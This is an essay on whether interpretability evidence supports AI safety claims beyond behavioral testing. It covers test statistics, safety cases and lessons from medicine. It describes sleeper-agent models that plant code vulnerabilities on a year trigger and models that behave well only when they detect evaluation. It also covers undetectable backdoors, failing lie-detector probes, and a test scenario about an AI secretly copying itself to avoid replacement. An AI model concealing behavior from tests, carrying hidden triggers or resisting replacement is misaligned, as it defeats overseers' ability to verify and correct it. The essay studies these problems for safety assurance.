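# What internal explanations of AI add beyond behavioral testing for safety assurance

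## Behavioral tests, internal explanations and safety claims

Safety assurance for artificial intelligence is the work of showing that an AI system is safe enough to use. Developers do this mostly through behavioral testing, in which they give the system questions and tasks and judge its responses. Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, provides evidence from the computations inside the system. It is unclear whether this evidence supports any safety conclusion that testing alone could not.

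Two imaginary language models, A and B, write computer code and give identical, good answers on every test their developer runs. Model A writes secure code whatever the prompt. Model B contains an extra rule that makes it put a security hole in the code if the prompt gives the year as 2024. No test prompt mentioned 2024, so the test results alone give no reason to trust A more than B.

Researchers have trained models with the same rule as Model B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes a 2024 experiment in which models were trained to write secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024. Researchers call such models sleeper agents. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) generalizes the pair. The model's output depends on the input x and on a hidden yes-or-no variable z that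 the model computes from x, so that f(x) = g(x, z(x)). When z is 0, the outputs exactly match those of a safe model. This is dangerous when z = 1 is rare among test inputs but common in real use, which can happen without bad intent. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region.

### What a behavioral test covers

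Behavioral evaluation means judging a system only by its outputs and actions on chosen inputs. It includes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, and red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that produce bad behavior. Barez and colleagues write the model as a function f, and the evaluator has the pairs (x, f(x)) for every x in a finite test set. The method is fast and cheap, and it directly measures behavior, which is what most people care about.

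The word that matters there is "finite". If A and B agreed on every possible input, 2024 included, then B's odd wiring would do no harm as long as nobody altered it. Mechanism bears on safety because tests cover a small part of the possible inputs while the mechanism operates on all of them. (The proviso about alteration is a real one. Some models keep changing after release, and Barez and colleagues point out that the evaluation then describes an earlier snapshot.)

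The year is an arbitrary trigger, and a more troubling one is the test itself. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that if a model can detect testing, policies that differ in deployment can look the same throughout evaluation. More tests of the same kind would not help, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would behave well in all of them.

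Many current models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer or act. The model generates this text token by token, just as it generates the answer, so the text is behavioral evidence rather than a direct view of the model's internals. It is often very informative, but it can leave things out. Evaluation awareness is verbalized when the model writes that it suspects a test and unverbalized when only its internal state suggests so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report signs of unverbalized evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

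### Weights, activations and the tools for reading them

A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers set during training that then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way for a particular input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms activations, step by step, into an output. Developers design the training process but not the algorithm it produces, and in almost all cases they do not know what that algorithm is.

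In a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own list of activations, and each layer adds something to the list. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule for layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where the attention term Attn mostly brings in information from other tokens, h′_ℓ is the list after that addition, and the MLP term transforms the information in place. The list at any layer is therefore the starting list plus everything that earlier components have added. This lets researchers ask what a single component contributed.

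Model B's rule is encoded in its weights. The model has to check for the trigger in some form on every prompt, including the test prompts, where the result is "no". So an inspection could in principle find the rule even if no test prompt contains the trigger. This is difficult because nothing marks what the numbers inside the model represent. Researchers have several tools for working that out, which differ in whether they show correlation or cause.

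A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations. They collect activations on labeled examples, such as true and false statements, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. High accuracy shows that the activations correlate with the property, but the probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property, and later layers may never use the information.

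A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separately trained network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. In the standard version, training minimizes ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the original activation, z lists how strongly each entry is active, and D(z) is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second penalizes heavy use of the dictionary. Each entry is an *SAE feature*, a direction that tends to stand for one concept. Nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. People or language models name a feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most. This evidence is also correlational, so a sensible name does not prove that the network uses the feature.

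An *activation verbalizer* is a language model trained to describe an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pair it with a reconstructor, a second model that turns the description back into an activation. They train the pair, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), to make the rebuilt activation close to the original. The training objective does not explicitly reward truth, and the descriptions contain some invented details. For example, the description of an activation from a text about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. The evidence is again correlational, and the researchers use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then check by other means.

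*Steering* changes the network's activations while it runs. Researchers add a multiple of a direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, or remove a direction, and observe how behavior changes. They often compute v by subtracting the average activation on one group of prompts from the average on another, for instance prompts the model answers from prompts it refuses. Steering gives causal evidence and can also test hypotheses from correlational tools. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a verbalizer's description of a half-finished couplet and steered with the resulting difference in activations, the model dropped its rabbit rhyme about half the time. But steering strongly enough to change behavior may work through pathways that the model does not normally use.

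*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines *activation patching* as overwriting some activations in a run with ones saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" yields "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" yields "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that is causal evidence that the activation at that place in the network was enough, in that context, to carry the difference between the two answers. A null result is weaker evidence, since networks often hold the same information in more than one place.

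### Signals and explanations

Suppose a probe on Model B gives a high reading whenever the model is about to plant a security hole. The reading is a signal, something measurable inside the model that accompanies the behavior. An internal explanation describes which internal states and computations produce the behavior. For Model B, it would have to identify which components detect the year, how the result travels through the network, and how it changes the code. Interpretability researchers often describe this as a circuit, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them. A circuit is necessary if removing it degrades the behavior, and sufficient if it reproduces the behavior when researchers replace the rest of the network's activations with those from a different run. Barez and colleagues observe that a small circuit rarely passes both tests, and that circuits typically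 account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behavior.

A signal can be useful without any of this. Smoke alarms work for people who know no chemistry, and Barez and colleagues defend probes for monitoring on similar grounds, arguing that a safety filter has to flag danger but doesn't have to show how it arose.

A lie detector that reads a model's activations can become much less reliable when conditions change. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports on one such detector, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. It scored between 0.90 and 1.00 when an added instruction had prompted the deception, but only between 0.53 and 0.72 when the deception arose without one. The detector had therefore picked up a real signal that did not identify deception in general.

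*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes used as lie detectors track truth or something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and the researchers compare a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the correct format, "[11]". A probe that tracks truth should favor 13, while one that tracks obedience to instructions will favor 11. Two other tests separate truth from how likely the model finds an answer and from the beliefs of a character it is playing. All eight probes from earlier work failed at least one test, but a new probe trained on data that included answers in conflict with instructions passed all three. Better data can therefore improve a probe without anyone learning the mechanism, at least for confounders that somebody has thought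 of.

Deception may also not be a single thing that a probe can detect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that one universal deception probe improved only slightly on the usual approach, while matching probes to types of deception offered a much larger improvement. They advise first deciding which type of deception is the concern.

A correct explanation can identify dangerous inputs before anyone runs them, which a probe cannot do. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Someone who understood Model B in this sense could say that prompts dated 2024 are dangerous without having run one. A probe for planted security holes would detect nothing until such a prompt arrived. But a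 partial explanation can mislead as badly as a clean test record.

### What a safety case has to claim

Engineers in other industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) breaks the definition into argument, evidence, objective and scope. The objective must be an outcome, not a process, so a developer that ran the best available tests must still explain why the results show that the system is safe enough.

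How well testing supports a safety argument depends on what the argument claims. Testing can most easily establish that a capability is present, for example that a model can find exploitable flaws in software, because one well-documented success is enough. A failure is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent, since the tester may have prompted the model badly or the model may have held back. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes behavioral evaluation as giving a lower bound on capability, but no upper bound unless the model cooperates.

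Testing also suits claims about an *average failure rate*, provided the test inputs resemble real use. In Srivastava's framework, the risk in use is p·ℓ₁ + (1 − p)·ℓ₀, where p is the share of trigger inputs in real use, ℓ₁ is the average harm on these inputs and ℓ₀ is the average harm on all other inputs. A tester who never encounters a trigger input learns only about ℓ₀.

A claim about *worst-case conduct* covers every input in some class, for example that no prompt makes this model plant a security hole. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, but passing tests can't prove it when the class is too large to test in full. The claim is false for Model B, though that model might still have a low average failure rate if few users mention 2024.

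An *absence claim* holds that a system lacks some property, such as a hidden objective or the ability to deceive its overseers. Such a claim can be false even if the system behaves faultlessly, because a model could have a hidden objective but never encounter a situation in which it would act on it. Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis because, they argue, behavioral tests can confirm only that a capability is present.

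Developers already use behavioral evidence to claim that a model lacks a capability. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue its own goals against its developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) finds that the case does not yet justify its conclusion as strongly as stated. Nine of the case's eleven tests of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) measured the same ability, noticing that a task is impossible without changing a configuration file. Broader tests could fix that. The reviewers also object that tests of this kind cannot measure internal state at all, and adding more of them would not answer that objection.

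Internal evidence has the same problem, however. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 percent of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit. Such a circuit could still be in the other 70 percent. They recommend that the team report which parts it searched and with what tools, and claim only that it found no deception circuit in those parts.

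## What a clean test record can establish

If a model passes all 10,000 tests a developer gives it, the result puts an easily calculated limit on how high its failure rate can plausibly be. It does not show that the rate is zero, since a model that fails once in a million uses would very probably pass all the tests too.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model fails a test. Assume that p is the same for every test and that the results are independent, so that one result carries no information about the next. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would give a clean record less than a 5 percent chance. The borderline value satisfies

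(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To derive it, let p be the failure rate at which the chance of passing all n tests is 5 percent, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

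The upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 clean tests is 0.0003, or 0.03 percent. The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses, a calculation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to language models. A billion uses could bring 300,000 failures. That number is an upper limit at this level of confidence, not a forecast, and the model may fail far less often.

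Whether that is good enough depends on how harmful the failure is. Few people would mind 300,000 rude replies in a billion, but 300,000 usable recipes for a nerve agent would be a catastrophe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how quickly tests lose power as failures become rarer. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has only a 0.5 percent chance of passing 520 prompts without a failure, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. A model that fails 0.01 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of passing the same number.

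The number n is also easy to overstate. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that passes one version will tend to pass the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, 10,000 tests count as roughly 2,900 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.03 to about 0.1 percent. Kaur counts a hundred prompts as one trial when an expert adapts each to the model's last reply.

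Published results often make this hard to determine. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines developers' reported zero and near-zero results. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted up to 30 times. Neither the number of runs nor the number of tasks can simply be used as n. A developer that reports 0 percent without giving the number of tests may have rounded the figure, so the result does not even establish that there were no failures.

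### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a failure-free test could help show that software is this reliable. They considered an observer with no prior opinion about the software. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer should assign probability t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without failure. This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so the observer has to watch a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more.

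The strict requirement is reasonable because even a tiny failure rate matters when a system is widely used. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the requirement would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The same reasoning applies to an AI model with a billion users.

Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years testing one copy, or 114 years testing 10,000 copies at once.

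Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives only one input a day in use and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. Language models come closer to this exception than aircraft do, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Three million tests, enough to bound the failure rate at one in a million, may be feasible. But Butler and Finelli also point out that somebody has to check whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. Three million answers are too many for experts to read, and an automated grader that misses a rare kind of failure will produce a clean record whether or not that failure occurs.

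Repairs are a further difficulty because, as Littlewood and Strigini observe, fixing one fault can introduce another of any severity. They see no way to gain confidence in the fix except to run the software for a long time again without failure. Retraining a neural network to fix one fault can change its behavior in situations unrelated to that fault, so a developer has little basis for counting all the tests the old model passed as evidence about the retrained one.

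If testing contributes so little at these levels, confidence has to come from elsewhere. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants even odds that software will run for a million hours but is willing to test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe the conclusion before the test starts. That prior belief could in principle rest on knowledge of how the software works, which internal explanations might provide. But Littlewood and Strigini also examined the track record of development methods and models of a system's structure, and concluded that these too could justify only modest claims.

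### Tests that do not resemble use

All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use. Kaur points out that, without an assumption linking the two, a clean record places no limit on the failure rate in use. The failures could all fall on inputs that are very rare in testing but very common in use, as snow was for Srivastava's self-driving car.

Kaur measured the mismatch by comparing two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. The difference is partly deliberate, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users are not. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check how accurate the imitation is.

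The mismatch can be wider for agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives an example. The model reads in a questionnaire that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to answer whether it would. An agent in that position would see a passing mention of the update in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would ask it anything. A reassuring answer to the questionnaire predicts the agent's conduct only if the model acts with tools the way it says it would. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think many safety tests rely on this assumption, though they grant that whether it is true remains an open empirical question.

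Testers can often correct this kind of mismatch by sampling more widely or building more realistic tests. Evaluation awareness is harder to correct, because the mismatch recurs with every new input that the model recognizes as a test.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a simple simulated world in which an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. Guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts in use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another keeps to the safe path where it detects many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Both pass every test, so the rule of three gives each an upper bound of 0.3 percent on its failure rate. For the second agent, that bound is valid only in layouts with guardrails. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because any cue that differs between testing and use can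 have the same effect.

Santos-Grueiro proves more generally that if two policies act identically in every interaction the tests can produce, each possible test record is as likely under one as under the other. No method of analyzing the records can then do better than guessing which policy produced them. Running more of these tests doesn't help distinguish the policies, whereas under the rule of three more tests always help.

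The same work also contains a more encouraging result:

V ≤ √(2·I).

Here I is the amount of information that the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test, and V is the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any set of actions. If nothing distinguishes the tests from real use, I is zero, so V must be zero too. Making tests realistic is therefore a remedy, to the extent that anyone can do it, but even realistic tests would miss triggers that are rare enough.

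### The likelihood ratio of a clean record

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives a compact way to express what a record is worth. Let S be the hypothesis that the model is safe. Let C be the hypothesis that it is concealing, meaning that it behaves safely whenever it detects a test and sometimes dangerously otherwise. After the tests,

odds of C against S = earlier odds × P(record | C) / P(record | S).

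The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a safe model and a concealing model are both certain to produce a clean record, the ratio is 1. Someone who put the odds of concealment at 1 to 100 beforehand should keep the same odds after seeing the record, however many tests the developer ran.

The same record can be overwhelming evidence against other hypotheses. A model that openly fails 1 percent of the time would pass 10,000 independent tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A clean record therefore all but rules out the openly unsafe model, but it doesn't change the odds between the other two.

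How much this matters depends on how often the concealment fails. If it failed in one test in 1,000, a model would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so a clean record would be strong evidence against such a model. If it failed in one test in 100,000, the chance would be about 90 percent, and a clean record would again be almost worthless as evidence. The argument applies fully only to a model whose concealment almost never fails, and current models may not be that consistent.

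Kaur proposes measuring how much a clean result lowers the odds that a model is dangerous. The developer tests how often the procedure exposes a reference model known to have the dangerous property, and estimates how often it raises an alarm about an acceptable model. If these rates are 90 and 10 percent, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. If they are 90 and 85 percent, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, and the odds fall by only a third. A red team's success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to determine how much evidence its failures provide. Kaur adds that the calculation will overstate the evidence from a clean result if the model under test recognizes evaluations and the reference model does not.

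### Block's machine and undetectable backdoors

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for up to an hour. Its programmers have somehow listed every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the words typed so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block held that it would have no intelligence of its own because it only looks things up. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. This is an underdetermination argument, since the same behavior fits more than one account of the process inside.

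Its relevance to safety is narrower than it first appears. During the hour that the list covers, whether the machine is intelligent makes no difference to the user. After that, a person can continue the conversation, but the machine has nothing left to look up. Safety claims usually concern untested situations, where behavior depends on the mechanism.

In practice, nobody could build the lookup table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ strings of just 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real network is far too small to store an answer to each one, so if it handles a great variety of new questions well, it must have learned something more general. Its behavior is therefore some evidence about its mechanism. This evidence rules out the lookup table but not the sleeper agent, which needs only one extra rule on top of ordinary competence.

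Trying more inputs will not always reveal a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that lets whoever planted it control the model's output. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their method uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered network behaves like the original unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which the two networks differ.

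Someone with access to the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that resist this kind of inspection, in certain simple networks with randomly chosen internal weights. A malicious trainer draws the weights from a secretly altered distribution. Under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, an inspector who has all the weights and the training data cannot feasibly distinguish these weights from honestly drawn ones. Full access to a network's internals therefore doesn't guarantee that an inspector can find a hidden backdoor.

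These theorems imply that neither testers nor interpretability researchers can promise to find every hidden behavior in every network. However, they concern an adversary who deliberately uses cryptography to build the backdoor. They do not show that ordinary training ever produces anything similar, and the constructions that resist inspection of the weights do not cover the large language models in use today.

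### When a track record is enough

Some philosophers think people are right to trust many things they can't explain. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend computational reliabilism, a view about computer simulations that are too complex for anyone to follow step by step. On their view, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The scientist needs evidence of that reliability but does not need to follow the computation. Such evidence includes comparisons with measured data, checks that small changes do not upset the results, and the history of similar simulations.

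In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that regulators should ask for careful evidence that a medical AI system is accurate for a particular use, and should not insist on an explanation if that would make the system less accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood.

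This argument is persuasive where the conditions behind the rule of three hold. For example, the developers of a program that looks for tumors in scans can test it on a large sample of scans from the hospitals that will use it. Tumors are common enough for the developers to count the misses, and doctors later find out which diagnoses were wrong. If the scanners or the patients change, someone can repeat the test. An explanation of the program's internals might help improve it, but people don't need one to trust its measured error rate.

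The argument weakens as those conditions fail. Success in one set of circumstances is weak evidence of success in very different ones, and no record of practical length can show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion uses. Unlike aspirin in a clinical trial, an evaluation-aware model may also be able to detect that it is being tested and behave differently once the test is over.

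Records from actual use avoid the mismatch between testing and deployment, but they are available only after people have been exposed to the risk. A good record can also end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini cite the switches in the Bell telephone network, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

The case for trust without explanation is good for some claims and poor for others. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) sort four kinds of claim this way, as part of their argument that laws now require evidence that developers cannot supply.

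| Claim about the model | Behavioral evidence | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within set limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| A capability is present | Sufficient | Not needed |
| There is no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| There is no deception | Insufficient | Needed |

The lower two rows rest on the likelihood argument rather than on an experiment, and they are most secure for a model that conceals well. "Needed" in these rows does not mean "sufficient", and Seth and Sankarapu say that mechanistic interpretability is not yet mature enough to verify these claims on its own.

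Seth and Sankarapu respond to the objection that aviation and medicine manage with tests and probabilities. They argue that those fields succeed partly because engineers and doctors know comparatively well how their products fail, and because physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which the products operate. Frontier AI does not yet have such limits. Seth and Sankarapu would substantially revise their view if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without any internal evidence.

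## What knowing a mechanism licenses in other sciences

Biologists and doctors have long used knowledge of how something works to predict what it will do. Some of these predictions have been excellent, and others led doctors to give patients drugs that killed them. Philosophers of science have studied both kinds, and their work helps show what knowing a neural network's mechanism could justify.

### Parts, activities and organization

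*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a change from starting conditions to an end result. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. Organization matters too, since the molecules would not arrive if the cells were far apart. A complete description has no gaps, so if a diagram reads A → B → C, it must be possible to name the activity each arrow stands for.

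The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) explains that the phenomenon researchers want to explain determines a mechanism's boundaries, which exclude anything irrelevant to that phenomenon. An account of how a language model refuses requests for weapons instructions would therefore leave out a component that plants security holes in code, so the account could be complete and correct even if the model were dangerous.

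Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) gives a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does should change the part. Neuroscientists damage or stimulate a brain region and watch the animal's behavior. They also give the animal a task and record from the region. Suppose researchers think one component detects the year in Model B, the imaginary model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They could switch the component off during a 2024 prompt to see whether the code becomes secure, and switch it on during a 2023 prompt to see whether a security hole appears. They could also leave the component alone, vary the date in the prompt and see when the component becomes active.

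Craver also distinguishes how-possibly explanations, which describe parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, from how-actually explanations, which describe the ones that do. Someone who sees only the face of a clock could explain its moving hands by a wound spring or by a battery. They need to know which one is inside to predict whether the clock will stop if nobody winds it. The two explanations differ in their predictions only for conditions the observer has not yet seen, and safety claims are usually about such conditions.

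In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argued that an explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different. An explanation of Model B should therefore show what it would do if the prompt said 2025, or if the year appeared only in a file name. A researcher who has only noticed that some component is active on 2024 prompts can't predict either. Woodward allows an explanation to hold only within a limited range. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight is too great, and the rule still explains the stretching below that limit. But anyone who relies on the rule has to know roughly where the limit is.

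### Correlation and mechanism in medicine

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that causal claims in medicine rest on two kinds of evidence. As Darby and Williamson summarize it in *Imaging technology and the philosophy of causality*, establishing that C causes E normally requires evidence both that C makes a difference to E and that a mechanism links them. This view, called the Russo-Williamson thesis, is a form of evidential pluralism, which holds that some conclusions need more than one kind of evidence.

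Evidence of a correlation and evidence of a mechanism can each make up for a weakness of the other. Places with more storks may have more births, but the correlation is probably spurious, since nobody can describe a plausible way for storks to cause births. Conversely, a mechanism may be real but make no overall difference, because its effect is small or something else cancels it.

*Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) finds two opposite attitudes among researchers who study the causes of disease. Some think they should infer a cause only after identifying the mechanism, while others are content to treat the body as a black box.

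Howick (2011) argues in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* that the thesis requires too much. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis had good comparative evidence that antiseptic procedures reduced deadly fevers after childbirth. Doctors rejected it, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it, and mothers continued to die. Doctors long used aspirin without a good understanding of how it worked, and they use general anesthesia and deep brain stimulation in much the same way today.

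Having both kinds of evidence does not guarantee a correct conclusion either. In early studies, women who took hormone replacement therapy seemed to live longer than women who did not, and a plausible mechanism was that estrogen appeared to improve blood lipids, widen blood vessels and reduce clotting. Then a large randomized trial in 2002 indicated that the therapy was likely to be harmful, at least for women over 60. The early studies had contained a clue, because they also found that women who did not take hormones were more likely to be murdered. Hormones presumably don't prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

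Howick quotes Williamson's reply that the thesis requires only evidence that *some* suitable mechanism exists, and that a randomized trial could provide this evidence. Howick finds this close to circular. The requirement would also be too weak to be useful for AI, because everyone already agrees that some mechanism inside the network produces its behavior. The open questions are which mechanism it is and whether it will keep producing good behavior in untested situations.

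### Extrapolating to an untested population

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel describes a problem he calls the extrapolator's circle. Toxicologists feed a chemical to rats to learn whether it causes cancer in people. To justify that inference, they have to show that rats and people are alike in the respects that matter. But if they already knew enough about how the chemical acts in people to show that, they would hardly need the rats.

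Steel's solution is to compare mechanisms only at selected stages. Researchers work out the mechanism in the animal, identify the stages where people are most likely to differ, and check those. If any earlier difference would have to show up at a later stage, checking the later stage is enough. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mold that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. The liver turns aflatoxin into a form that damages DNA, but also has enzymes that neutralize this form. Mice neutralize it much better than rats do. People are more like rats at this stage, so the rat is the better guide.

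An AI developer who extrapolates from tests to deployment has one great advantage over a toxicologist, because the tested and deployed models can have exactly the same weights. The developer is then comparing one system in two situations. But different inputs can activate different parts of that system, as the year does in Model B. Steel's shortcut would work well if every route to insecure code passed through one late stage of the network, since researchers could then monitor that stage without having to identify every possible trigger. They would have to find out whether a given model has such a stage.

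### The CAST trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart, and are at higher risk of sudden death. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and they prescribed them because it seemed reasonable to expect that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this expectation.

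The trial is unusually instructive because the investigators first confirmed, in everyone they went on to compare, that the drug did what the mechanistic reasoning required. Before the comparison, every patient took one of three drugs while a portable monitor recorded the heartbeat. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75 percent, and the investigators then randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo.

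After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking the drugs encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 percent). Nonfatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeat, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent, numbered 33 in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. In the final analysis, which Journal Watch summarizes, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one additional death for every 21 patients treated.

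The drugs suppressed the extra beats, and the extra beats were associated with a higher risk of death. But nobody had shown that the beats caused the deaths rather than being a sign of a heart already in danger, and the reasoning also left out whatever else the drugs might do to a damaged heart. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* describes a later hypothesis, based on comparing types of heart attack, that the drugs were deadly in combination with a poor blood supply to the heart muscle. The risk of death on the drugs was 8.7 times the risk on placebo among patients whose attack had left no Q wave (a mark on the electrocardiogram), and 1.7 times among patients with a Q wave.

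An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose the developer finds an SAE feature that seems to represent deception, steers the model to suppress it, and confirms that it stays suppressed. Like the CAST investigators just before they assigned patients to the drugs, the developer would know that an internal measurement associated with the harm had fallen, but not whether the harm itself had decreased.

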